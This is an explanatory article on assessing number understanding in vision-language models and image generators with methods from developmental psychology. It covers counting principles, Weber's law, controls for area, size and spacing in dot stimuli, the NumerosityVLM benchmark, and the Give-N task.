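# Testing number understanding in vision-language models with methods from developmental psychology

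## What it means to understand number, and how the question reached AI

Many three-year-olds can recite the number words from "one" to "ten" but, when asked for three objects, hand over a handful or everything on the table. Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, tested 143 children with an average age of three years and nine months. The 129 who completed a counting test counted to about 14 on average. On another test, in which children had to put a stated number of toy fish on a plate, 42 of the 143 did not get as far as three. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.34, so how far a child can count is a poor guide to what the child thinks the words mean.

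Developmental psychologists have studied cases like this for decades. Their tests separate children who grasp number from children who respond to something that goes along with it, such as the length of a row or the rhythm of a memorised list. AI researchers have recently begun to use these methods to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, and image generators, which produce images from text requests. A VLM that outputs "seven" for a photograph of seven apples is correct, but whether it understands number depends on what it outputs for seven scattered dots or for the same apples pushed together, and on what "understands number" means.

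### Abilities that come apart

Numerosity is the number of items in a set. Three spoons and three knocks on a door have the same numerosity but little else in common. A subject shows numerical abstraction if it treats sets as equal or different in number regardless of how the items look, how they are arranged, or whether they are presented as pictures, sounds or words. This is hard to establish because numerosity seldom changes alone. Seven apples, for example, usually cover more of a table than four do. Total area, item size, density and outline are non-numerical cues, meaning visible quantities that tend to vary with number and that a subject can respond to instead.

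"Understands number" can mean telling two sets apart by number, naming a set's size, producing a set of a stated size, counting, recognizing that a set's number stays the same when its items move, or applying number to new objects and formats. A subject can have one of these abilities without another.

Telling sets apart is the least demanding task and needs no words. *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Counting Ability*, which follows a scheme by Davis and Perusse, treats it as the simplest form of numerical competence and counting as a higher one. Naming a size also requires linking the quantity to a word or numeral, and that link can fail even when the sets can be told apart. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small VLM from scratch on pictures of Go boards with at most 49 black stones, and trained its language part to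 count up to 99 characters in text. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model's written counts were never correct. But when it had to output "True" or "False" for whether a board and a string of characters matched in number, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy on this matching task began to fall midway through the 50-to-99 range. The result shows that a model can score zero on "how many?" and still have some sensitivity to quantity. It does not show that the model had an exact count it could not express, because a rough sense of amount may be enough for many of those comparisons.

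Producing a set of a given size is another separate ability. The standard test is the Give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child to hand over a stated number of objects. The child's knower level is the highest number word whose meaning the child reliably shows on this task. Silver and colleagues compared it with an easier task, in which the child sees two pictures, say of four ducks and five ducks, and points to the one with four. For numbers one or two above their knower level, the children pointed correctly 57 percent of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. For larger numbers they were guessing. Children can therefore recognize slightly larger numbers than they can produce. The same distinction applies to AI. A VLM that reports how many cups are in a picture is naming the size of a set, while an image generator that draws five cups on request is producing a set.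 If one system succeeds at one of these tasks, that is no evidence that a different system can do the other.

Conservation of number is the knowledge that rearranging a set does not change how many items it has. A child who counts well may still lack this knowledge and judge that the longer of two rows with the same number of items has more. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* describes this error as lasting until the age of six or seven.

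A high score on one kind of picture can be most misleading about whether a model can apply number to new material. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight VLMs pictures of one to ten items in different styles. Qwen3-VL-8B was correct on 73 percent of the pictures with plain black dots, 70 percent of those with coloured polygons and 89 percent of those with photorealistic objects. A person would find the dots at least as easy as the photographs. Che and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' training data, which seems likely, and it means that what the model has learned about number depends partly on how the items look. These are small models and the scores will date quickly, but the comparison across formats is worth copying because a single average over the three sets would have hidden the gap.

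Children have similar trouble using counting for a purpose. *An approach to preschool task design* describes a set of tasks for older preschoolers in which counting is first a procedure on its own, then a sensible way to do something in a familiar situation, and finally a tool within another activity. The success rate fell from 42.9 percent to 10.7 percent and then to 1.8 percent, which was one child.

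### Small sets, large sets and Weber's law

Shown three coins, adults recognise the number at a glance, without counting and nearly without error. Psychologists call this subitizing, and it works for sets of up to about four items. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* reserves the term for cases where the person also produces the number word, which is why children under two rarely show it. Infants have a similar ability. On a widely held account, which Silver and colleagues review, an object tracking system present from birth keeps a separate mental record for each of up to three or four objects, and so represents small sets exactly without words.

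For larger sets, people who judge the number of items without counting must estimate it, using a capacity called the approximate number system. The error in these estimates grows in proportion to the size of the set. This pattern is called Weber's law, after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who found it in judgements of weight. In the usual mathematical model, a person's internal estimates of a set of n items scatter around n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w is a constant for that person. If w is 0.2, estimates of 10 items typically miss by about 2 and estimates of 40 by about 8, which is 20 percent in both cases.

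The same model predicts how well people compare two sets. Its prediction depends on the difference between the larger set n₂ and the smaller set n₁, divided by the combined noise, w√(n₁² + n₂²). The larger the result, the more often people pick the larger set. Multiplying both set sizes by the same number doesn't change the result, so for a given w only their ratio matters. With w at 0.2, the predicted accuracy is 74 percent for both 10 against 12 and 40 against 48. It is 57 percent for 40 against 42, even though they differ by two, as 10 and 12 do.

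Errors in counting grow more slowly with the number of items than errors in estimation. If a person skips or double-counts each item with the same small, independent probability, the spread of the totals grows with the square root of n, the number of items. Going from 10 items to 40 then doubles the typical error, whereas with estimation it would quadruple. A tester who records the size of the errors as well as their frequency can therefore learn something about how the subject arrived at its answers.

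Children's choices in the pointing task showed signs of both number systems. The odds of a correct choice were about five times higher when both pictures showed four items or fewer, and between three and four times higher when the ratio between the sets was large (1:2 or 1:3) than when it was small (3:4 or 4:5). Silver and colleagues conclude that children use the two systems together when they interpret a number word.

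Che and colleagues report that VLMs, like humans, are precise for small sets and noisy for large ones. In a two-dimensional map of one model's internal states, pictures with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots overlapped. These results are suggestive, but accuracy falls with set size under almost any imperfect procedure, and small numbers are presumably also the most common in training data. Errors that grow in proportion to set size would be better evidence of an approximate number system.

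### Five principles of counting

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel, in *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), broke correct counting into five principles:

- **One-to-one:** each item gets one number word, and only one.
- **Stable order:** the number words come in the same order every time.
- **Cardinal:** the last word of the count gives the size of the set.
- **Abstraction:** any collection will do, whatever kinds of item it contains.
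- **Order irrelevance:** the count may start at any item and take the rest in any order.

Children acquire these principles at different ages. According to *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*, they start learning the order of the number words at around two or three, and gradually come to understand between four and five that the last word stands for the total (the cardinal principle). Silver and colleagues put the cardinal principle at three or four. Order irrelevance seems to come later still. In a study discussed in *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, four-year-olds could generally say how many ducks were in a row and circle that many, but only children aged five and over could say how many there would be if they counted from the other end.

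A child who recites number words may satisfy stable order and nothing else. *Differential Development of Children's Understanding of the Cardinality of Small Numbers* calls such early attempts a numerically meaningless recitation. Language models invite comparison with these children because they learn from text in which "seven" follows "six" an enormous number of times. The comparison is limited, however, because a VLM can give the right total without producing any sequence of number words. Understanding why requires a rough account of how a VLM gets from the picture to the answer.

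### From a picture to a written number

A VLM's software cuts an image into small square patches, and a network called the vision encoder turns the patches into vectors (long lists of numbers) that serve as image tokens. The model therefore receives pieces of the image rather than a list of objects. In Qwen3-VL, as Pang and colleagues describe it, a patch is 16 pixels wide and each two-by-two block of patches becomes one token, so a 512-by-512-pixel image yields 256 tokens. One large apple may spread over dozens of tokens, and several distant birds may fall into one. (Pang and colleagues drew their stones exactly 32 pixels wide to avoid this.) The image tokens join the tokens of the written question in a single sequence, which a language model processes through many layers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. If "7" is the most probable, the model answers 7. This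 procedure does not force the model to process the items one at a time, though a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can list them as it goes.

Che and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets from an image to a number, using pairs of dot pictures that differed in number but had the same layout. They ran the model on one picture, replaced some of its internal states with those from the other, and checked whether the answer flipped. Before layer 15, replacing the states of the image tokens flipped the answer. In later layers, the influence shifted to the last token of the prompt and peaked at layer 23. The correct numeral became the leading candidate only in layers 27 and 28. The old distinction between sensing a quantity and naming it therefore corresponds to different stages of computation in at least one model.

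### The proposal to test models like children

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University, argued in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) that methods from his field can help researchers work out what representations lie behind a model's behaviour. The systems under discussion at the time were mostly text-only chatbots. He compared studying them to first contact with an alien intelligence, and children to aliens whom psychologists have been questioning for years. Number was not his main subject, although the essay's short reference list includes a study of how children learn to count.

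In a thread that April, Frank had already proposed rules for testing chatbots. Because outsiders could not rerun a commercial chatbot under identical conditions, he suggested treating such systems as "non-human subjects" and counting each generated answer as one measurement of one person. By that standard, a screenshot of one answer is very little evidence. He asked for at least dozens of test items and dozens of generations, and for several wordings of the task, because the wording alone can determine whether a child or a model succeeds. He also wanted an argument for the validity of the measure and a control condition that differs only in the ability being tested. After readers replied, he added that the items should not appear in the training data and that testers should vary settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

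Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who works on abstraction in humans and machines, took up Frank's framing in a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, on 4 December 2025. Her written version of the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives six principles:

1. Watch for your own anthropomorphic bias. A monkey's broad grin looks like happiness and signals terror.
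2. Doubt every hypothesis, your own included, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the stimuli, to find out whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the failures, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell has since published an article on the subject, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026), in *AI Magazine*.

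Her example for the second principle is about number. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out answers to sums with his hoof, and investigators declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when the questioner's face was hidden from him. The horse had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. More sums, or harder ones, would not have revealed this, because Hans would have kept getting them right.

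A more recent study illustrates the fourth principle. Mitchell's group gave AI models and people the same grid puzzles and asked for each answer and the rule behind it. People saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, while the models received them as text with a number for each colour. About 70 percent of the models' correct answers came with the intended rule, compared with about 90 percent of people's. Scoring the answers alone would have credited the models with more abstraction than their stated rules support.

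Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to reveal. A subject can perform well without the competence, as Clever Hans did, or have the competence and still perform badly. For example, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found small models that assigned suitable probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences but did badly when a prompt asked them to judge the grammar.

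In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can be valid for children but not for machines, which may have memorised the material or found a shortcut that no child would use. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, call for tests built specifically for AI instead, while *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* recommends borrowing from research on animals.

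Researchers can also inspect a model's internal workings, which they cannot do with a three-year-old. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to see what information they carry. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on four small VLMs that were counting up to nine objects, and concluded that the models often carry the correct count internally while giving a wrong one.

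## Separating number from area, size and density

Psychologists disagree about whether infants, who cannot explain what they respond to, notice number itself or only cues that tend to vary with it, such as area, size and density. In trying to settle this question, they developed the methods for making dot pictures that VLM testers need.

### Measuring what an infant notices

Researchers find out what infants can tell apart by timing how long the infants look at things. In a habituation study, the researcher shows an infant a series of pictures that share a property, such as having eight dots, until the infant loses interest. The researcher then alternates new pictures of eight dots with pictures of a different number of dots. If the infant looks longer at the different number, it has noticed a difference.

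*Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000) used a typical version of the habituation method. A trial began when the infant first looked at a picture for half a second and ended when it looked away for two seconds. The infant counted as habituated once its looking time over three trials in a row fell to half of what it had been over the first three. The observer who timed the looks could not see the pictures, and the parents faced away from them, so neither could cue the infant the way Clever Hans's questioners cued him.

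A longer look shows that the infant noticed some change, but not which one. An infant that does not look longer may have missed the change or found it uninteresting.

Studies from the early 1980s on reported that infants, even newborns, can tell two items from three. In most of these studies, a third item also added area, brightness and contour (the total length of the items' edges). *Number Versus Contour Length in Infants' Discrimination of Small Visual Sets* (Clearfield and Mix, 1999) tested whether infants respond to number or contour. Clearfield and Mix habituated 16 infants aged six to eight months to two or three black squares. In one condition, the infants first saw two squares with a total contour of 16 cm. They were then shown either three smaller squares with the same total contour or two larger squares with a total contour of 24 cm, the same as three squares of the original size.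 Looking time rose significantly for the new contour but not for the new number, and 13 of the 16 infants looked longer at the contour change.

Clearfield and Mix suggest that infants of this age may be unable to represent number separately from such cues, or may be able to but prefer contour when it is available. They add that area or brightness could have driven the result, since both vary with contour. This is a serious possibility because, in the condition above, the change in contour raised the squares' total area from 8 to 18 square centimetres, while the change in number lowered it only from 8 to about 5.

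### Eight dots against sixteen

Xu and Spelke used sets too large for infants to track item by item. They habituated eight six-month-olds to pictures of 8 dots and another eight to pictures of 16. Total area was the same on average for both numbers, so the 16 dots were smaller, and they were twice as dense. In the test pictures, dot size and density were constant, so total area and the width of the display doubled with number. An infant that attended only to density would have found both test pictures equally new. So would an infant that attended only to total area, because the total areas of the two test pictures were about equally far above and below what both groups had seen before.

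The infants looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7, and 12 of the 16 looked longer at the new one. In a second experiment, 16 other infants showed no sign of telling 8 dots from 12.

Xu and Spelke write that they equated contour as well, but the dot diameters they report imply otherwise. When 16 dots cover the same area as 8 larger ones, their edges add up to about 40 percent more. The test pictures had 38 cm of contour with 8 dots and 75 cm with 16. Infants habituated to 8 dots had seen an average of about 46 cm, and those habituated to 16 had seen about 65 cm. In both groups, the new number therefore came with the larger change in contour, so an infant that attended only to contour would also have looked longer at it. In the second experiment, the changes in contour were smaller, so the infants' failure to distinguish 8 from 12 could be explained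 by either number or contour. The infants may well have responded to number, but these results do not rule out contour, which Clearfield and Mix had proposed as the cue the year before.

Infants seem to use number with large sets and other cues with small ones. Xu and Spelke suggest that tracking the objects in a small set draws attention to the size and edges of each item. In their account, a larger set has too many items to track, so the infant takes in properties of the whole collection, including its number. Number discrimination also improves quickly with age. *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants* (Xu and Arriaga, 2007) found that ten-month-olds can tell 8 items from 12, but not 8 from 10.

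### From syllables to pictures

One way to avoid visual cues is to present one of the two sets as sounds, because a syllable has no area or outline. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) did this with infants who were 49 hours old on average. Each newborn heard two minutes of syllables in groups of a fixed number, for example four repetitions of one syllable, a pause, and four repetitions of another. While the sounds continued, the newborn saw four pictures of brightly coloured shapes, two with the matching number and two with a different one.

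| Numbers compared | Newborns who looked longer at the match |
|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 11 of 16 (not significant) |

Half the newborns in each experiment heard the smaller number and half the larger, so a general preference for fuller pictures cannot explain the result. Izard and colleagues also gave every group of syllables the same total duration and kept item size and density the same in all the pictures. A newborn that matched total duration to total area would therefore have preferred the same picture whatever it had heard. The weaker result for 4 and 8 suggests that newborns have an approximate sense of number but need a larger ratio than six-month-olds do to tell two numbers apart. The samples were small, however, and the researchers excluded another 50 newborns, most because they fussed or fell asleep.

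The groups of syllables lasted equally long, so twelve syllables came faster than four, and the pictures with twelve shapes had a larger total area. A newborn with no idea of number could have produced the same results by matching faster syllables to a larger area.

In *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth* (2026), Buiatti, Eccher and colleagues looked for the same match in the brain by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 21 newborns up to three days old. They used frequency tagging, in which a picture flickers at a fixed rate and the researcher measures the part of the brain's response that repeats at that rate. According to the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, in *Daug kas nustebs* (2026), the newborns heard syllables in groups of 4 or 12 for 90 seconds and saw 4 or 12 dots for up to 50 seconds. The response was weaker when the number of dots matched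 the number of syllables. Brains commonly respond less to something repeated, so Buiatti and colleagues conclude that the newborns' brains had registered the two numbers as the same.

This measure improves on looking time because it does not depend on what a newborn prefers to look at. But a weaker response to a match, like a longer look, leaves open what the sounds and the dots had in common, since 4 versus 12 is also a contrast between a little and a lot. The location of the effect is also unsettled. The news report places it in parieto-temporal areas, whereas *Neural Dynamics of Cross-Modal Numerosity Integration in Human Newborns*, by Buiatti, Eccher and Petrizzo, describes it over central regions. A larger study, *Newborn infants show neural sensitivity to changes in auditorily presented numerical information*, tested 104 sleeping newborns with sounds alone and also found sensitivity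 to number.

### A sense of number or a sense of magnitude

The broadest challenge to the idea of an inborn number sense came from Leibovich, Katzin and Harel (2016), in *From "sense of number" to "sense of magnitude"*. They propose that infants start with a sense of continuous magnitudes such as area and density, then learn from experience that more toys usually take up more space. Later, they learn to attend to number itself through number words. On this view, people judge number by combining all the available cues, and they need self-control to ignore a misleading cue.

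Leibovich and colleagues argue that newborns see too poorly to separate neighbouring items, and that infants cannot tell where one object ends and the next begins until about five months. They say it is unclear what a number of objects could mean to an infant who does not perceive separate objects. Izard and colleagues had used large shapes, 3 to 5 cm wide at a distance of 60 cm, which weakens the argument about eyesight but doesn't answer the argument about telling objects apart.

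Leibovich and colleagues also draw on Cantrell and Smith (2013), who point out that habituation itself may make number stand out. If a researcher varies the size and position of the dots from picture to picture and keeps only their number constant, number is the most stable feature of what the infant sees. The infant could notice this during the session even if it pays no attention to number outside the laboratory.

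The evidence from adults is harder to dismiss. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, asked adults to estimate how many dots were in pictures where no single visual cue predicted the number. The cues still influenced the estimates. Leibovich and colleagues describe a related experiment in which adults compared two sets. Differences in such cues accounted for about half of the variance that the statistical model explained.

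The article drew 29 published commentaries. One of them, *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* (2017), rejects the claim that infants do not represent number, but argues that number is more deeply connected to other magnitudes, even in adulthood, than Leibovich and colleagues propose. An effect of area on number judgements is compatible with both positions, because area can influence a person's answer even if they perceive number. The infant studies have not settled which position is right. More important for a tester, both sides agree that non-numerical cues influence number judgements even when the cues are useless, so making a cue uninformative does not stop a subject from using it.

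### Why no picture can hold everything else constant

The obvious remedy would be to draw two sets that differ in number and in nothing else. Two identities make this impossible:

- total area = number × area of each item
- outline area = number × area per item

The outline area, or convex hull, is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the whole set. The area per item is the outline area divided by the number of items, which is the inverse of density. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* calls the quantities on the left extrinsic, because they belong to the whole set, and the per-item quantities on the right intrinsic. If number changes, at least one other quantity in each line must also change.

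Contour is a further constraint because a round dot's contour grows in proportion to its diameter, while its area grows with the square of the diameter. The next table shows how the other quantities change when a tester doubles the number of dots and holds one quantity constant.

| Held constant | Area of each dot | Total area | Total contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each dot | same | × 2 | × 2 |
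| Total area | × 0.5 | same | × 1.41 |
| Total contour | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | same |

The second row shows the gap in Xu and Spelke's contour control, and it also shows that holding total area constant makes dot size a cue to number. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features* reports a correlation of −0.89 between the area of each item and the logarithm of number in one set of stimuli built this way.

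Many researchers therefore switch controls within an experiment. In one study that Leibovich and colleagues discuss, 14-year-olds judged whether a picture had more blue or more yellow dots. In half of the pictures the two colours had the same average dot size, and in the other half the same total area. Neither cue works throughout such a test, but each picture still contains a usable cue. The choice of controls also affects the scores. Leibovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did worst when the researchers manipulated four cues at once, better when they manipulated one, and best when every cue went along with number. Scores from tests with different controls are therefore not comparable, for people or for models.

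### Number, size and spacing

DeWind and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the approximate number system*, let the cues vary according to a plan and measure how much each one sways the answers. They place every picture of dots on three axes:

- **Number** is the number of dots.
- **Size** is the area of each dot multiplied by the total area.
- **Spacing** is the outline area multiplied by the area per item.

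If the tester enlarges the dots without changing their number, the area of each dot, the total area and size all increase. If the tester adds dots and keeps size constant, the area of each dot shrinks and the total area grows by the same factor. Going from 8 dots to 32, for example, halves the area of each dot and doubles the total. Spacing is the equivalent measure for outline and density. On a logarithmic scale, the axes for number, size and spacing are at right angles, so the tester can vary each one independently.

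The subject sees many pairs of pictures and picks the one with more dots. A regression then estimates how the choices depend on the three ratios between the right picture and the left:

z = b₀ + b₁ ln(number ratio) + b₂ ln(size ratio) + b₃ ln(spacing ratio)

The cumulative normal curve converts z into the probability of choosing the right-hand picture. A z of 0 gives 50 percent, and a z of 1 gives 84 percent. The term b₀ measures a preference for one side. The number coefficient b₁ measures precision and, with natural logarithms, is about 1/(√2 × w), where w is the constant from Weber's law. The other two coefficients measure bias and are zero for a subject that responds only to number.

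The following pair is an invented example, with areas in square pixels.

| | Left | Right | Right ÷ left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Area of each dot | 900 | 400 | 0.44 |
| Total area | 7,200 | 4,800 | 0.67 |
| Size | 6.48 million | 1.92 million | 0.30 |
| Outline area | 80,000 | 60,000 | 0.75 |
| Area per item | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Spacing | 800 million | 300 million | 0.375 |

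The right picture has more dots, but they are smaller and closer together, so the pair is incongruent. Suppose a subject has a number coefficient of 3.5, which corresponds to a w of about 0.2, and no bias. Then z is 3.5 × 0.405, or 1.42, and the subject chooses correctly 92 percent of the time. A second subject has the same number coefficient but also has coefficients of 0.5 each for size and spacing. The logarithms of the size and spacing ratios are −1.22 and −0.98, so z falls to 0.32 and accuracy to 63 percent.

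A congruent pair has the opposite effect. If the 12 dots are each one and a half times as large as the 8 dots and fill twice the outline area, the second subject is right 99 percent of the time. This subject averages 81 percent over the two pairs, a seemingly good score that hides the bias.

The coefficients also help to identify which cue a subject uses. Total area depends equally on number and size, so a subject that goes by total area alone has equal coefficients for the two. Such a subject would wrongly choose the left picture in the example above. A subject that goes by outline area alone has equal coefficients for number and spacing. Contour is the hardest cue to detect, because a subject that relies on it has a size coefficient only a third as large as its number coefficient. In the space of the three axes, contour lies 18 degrees from number, while total area lies 45 degrees away.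 This may partly explain why the argument about contour in infants has lasted so long.

In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) gave this test to 40 adults and 144 small neural networks, using the same pictures for both. The adults chose correctly 83 percent of the time, and number was by far the strongest influence on their choices, but 35 of the 40 also showed a significant bias from size or spacing. The networks first learned to model dot pictures without any information about number, and a simple classifier then learned the comparison task from their internal states. After one pass through the training pictures, the networks' choices were closer to contour than to number. After 200 passes they were closest to number, and the estimated w had fallen from 0.32 to 0.22. Testolin and colleagues note a similar change between four-year-olds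 and adults.

These results show that the method works on machines, although the models tested were not VLMs, and that it can reveal a change that accuracy alone would not explain. Leibovich and colleagues object that it is unclear how strongly number correlates with the other magnitudes in the stimuli used by DeWind and colleagues, and that number may stand out because it varies less than the cues do. A tester can meet the first objection by publishing the correlations, and the second by varying number over as wide a range as the cues.

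### What NumerosityVLM found

*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied controls of this kind to seven open models released between 2021 and 2025. Its benchmark, NumerosityVLM, has 10,800 computer-generated pictures of apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each picture shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 items, and there are 50 pictures for each combination of number, kind of item and condition. The models had to choose the number from a list of options, where guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time.

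The models fell into two tiers. In the stronger tier, Qwen3VL-8B was correct on 84.0 percent of the pictures, Qwen3VL-4B on 77.7, InternVL3-8B on 77.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on 71.3. In the weaker tier, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.2 percent, CLIP 20.4 and InternVL3-1B 15.6, and these models tended to repeat a few answers regardless of the picture. Fu and colleagues probed the models layer by layer and associated the gap between the tiers mainly with the language part of the models.

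| Condition | What the picture shows | Stronger tier | Weaker tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | items of 50 × 50 pixels, placed at random | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size-Incongruent | total area fixed at 250,000 pixels | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space-Incongruent | items of 50 × 50 pixels inside an outline of roughly fixed perimeter | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Texture-Ablated | baseline items as one-colour silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
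| Shape-Ablated | baseline items as coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Color-Ablated | the same dots in grey | 80.9% | 17.8% |

The stronger models did better on grey dots than on textured objects in the same positions. Che and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-VL-8B, which did best on photorealistic objects. Neither dots nor objects are easier for every model, so a tester needs both.

Models in the stronger tier were 95 percent accurate for one to four items, 86 percent for 5 to 20 and 52 percent for 20 to 100. Above 50 items, all seven models gave answers that were too low on average. The fall in accuracy doesn't look like the effect of Weber's law, under which errors grow in proportion to set size. From 5 upwards, each answer option is roughly one and a half times the one before, so errors of that kind would make most neighbouring options about equally hard to tell apart. The stronger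 models may be using something close to exact counting for smaller sets, which breaks down with larger ones.

The most surprising result came from the Size-Incongruent condition, which holds total area constant. In the baseline, total area grows with number, so a model that relied on area as a cue should do worse when area is fixed. Both tiers of models instead did significantly better, the weaker tier by 12 percentage points. This improvement does not establish that the models ignore total area or that the benchmark has isolated number.

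Item size is another possible explanation. With the total area fixed at 250,000 pixels, a single item measures 500 by 500 pixels, and each item in a set of four measures 250 by 250, which is 25 times the area of a baseline item. The side falls to about 151 pixels at 11 items and 93 at 29, and reaches the baseline's 50 only at 100. Items in every set below 100 were therefore easier to see than in the baseline. This matters most for models that shrink the picture before processing it. CLIP reduces it to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into patches 32 pixels wide. A baseline item is then about 11 pixels wide, a third of a patch, while each item in the fixed-area set of four is about 55 pixels wide. Visibility cannot explain everything, since InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B have the same listed input size but very different scores.

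The fixed total area also makes item size a perfect cue to number. Dividing 250,000 by the area of any one item gives the number of items, so a model could in principle answer without using the rest of the picture. The models had no examples of this exact rule to learn from, but they may have learned from ordinary photographs that large items tend to be few. Better visibility seems more likely to explain most of the gain, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

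A further test could show each number of items at several item sizes. If size matters because it affects visibility, answers should move closer to the true number as items grow. If the models treat size as a cue to number, their answers should fall as items grow, even below the true number. The existing pictures allow a first check, because each number below 100 appears with two item sizes and Fu and colleagues recorded the item area, total area and coordinates for every picture. At 100 items, the two conditions have the same item size and total area, so a clear difference in answers there would point to noise or some other flaw.

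The Space-Incongruent condition has a similar problem, though its results hardly differ from the baseline. Because the outline is roughly fixed, density rises with number and becomes a cue instead. Both conditions control for less than their names suggest, because in each the tester removed one cue by strengthening another.

Fu and colleagues also compared how much of the variation in accuracy was associated with the choice of model and with the condition. Partial omega squared, their measure of effect size, was 0.325 for the choice of model and 0.005 for the condition. Visual cues could still matter, because the figure for condition averages over cues that may have pushed the answers in opposite directions. The choice of model will also account for a large share of the variation in any comparison that includes both CLIP and Qwen3VL-8B.

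### Building a fair set of pictures

A tester can combine the methods above to test a model with dots. The same procedure works for apples or birds if the tester measures their area and edges from the finished image.

1. **Vary number, size and spacing independently.** Choose several levels of each, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and use every combination. *A neural basis for the visual sense of number and its development*, for example, used 8, 11, 16, 23 and 32 dots and let the other dimensions vary over the same fourfold range. For n dots, the area of each dot is then √(size ÷ n), and the outline area is √(spacing × n).

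2. **Make sure the model can see every item.** Work out how wide the smallest dot will be after the model has resized the picture, and check that the model detects single dots of that width. Keep the dots apart as well. The pictures in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* leave at least one dot diameter between any two edges.

3. **Include congruent and incongruent pairs.** In a quarter of the pairs, the larger set should also have the greater size and spacing. In another quarter it should have less of both, and in the remaining half more of one and less of the other. Show each pair in both left-right orders. Report accuracy separately for the four kinds, because a score well below 50 percent on incongruent pairs is strong evidence that the model is following a cue.

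4. **Record the cues for every picture.** Save the number, the area of each item, total area, contour, outline area, area per item and coordinates. Before running the test, check that size and spacing have almost no correlation with number, and publish the correlations of the individual cues too. Some of these cannot be zero, and readers need to know which.

5. **Run a regression on the answers.** For pairs, use the equation given earlier. For "how many?" questions, regress the logarithm of the model's answer on the logarithms of number, size and spacing. A model that responds only to number and is right on average will have a coefficient close to 1 for number and close to 0 for the other two. A positive size coefficient means that the model gives higher answers when the same number of dots is drawn larger.

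## Asking for a given number of objects

An infant who looks longer at 16 dots than at 8 has noticed a difference, but may not know what "eight" means. Psychologists test children's understanding of number words with the Give-N task, in which the child has to hand over a stated number of objects. Researchers can give image generators a similar test by prompting them for a specific number of objects, such as "five lemons".

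### How the task works

Most versions of this task derive from two papers by the psychologist Karen Wynn, *Children's Understanding of Counting* (1990) and *Children's Acquisition of the Number Words and the Counting System* (1992). *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* describes a script in which the child has ten rubber ducks and a blue plate that serves as a pond.

1. The experimenter puts one duck in the pond, takes it out again and asks the child to put one duck in.
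2. If the child does so, the experimenter asks for two.
3. When the child has finished, the experimenter asks "Is that two ducks?" and then "Can you count to make sure?", whether or not the number is right.
4. After a correct set and a correct count, the experimenter asks for one more duck than before, up to six. After a wrong set, the experimenter asks for one fewer.

The requests soon settle around the largest number the child can manage. *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?* used a fixed list instead, asking for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 buttons three times each in a mixed order. Some children did not finish the list, but fatigue isn't a problem when testing a model, and giving every subject the same requests makes their errors comparable.

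Follow-up questions can hint that the first answer was wrong. In the button study, only children who had given a wrong number were invited to count and fix it, so the invitation itself was a hint. Asking every child to count, as in the duck script, avoids this. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, the experimenter also looked away while a child counted out the set, and gave positive feedback whatever the result. These precautions guard against the Clever Hans problem. A follow-up question gives a model a second attempt, so a tester should report first and second attempts separately.

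### From answers to a knower level

*Early number word learning* classifies a child as a three-knower, for example, if they give three toy cars correctly at least two times out of three and fail at least two times out of three when asked for four. A child who gives five correctly at least two times out of three is a cardinal-principle knower, which means they can use counting to produce a set of the requested size.

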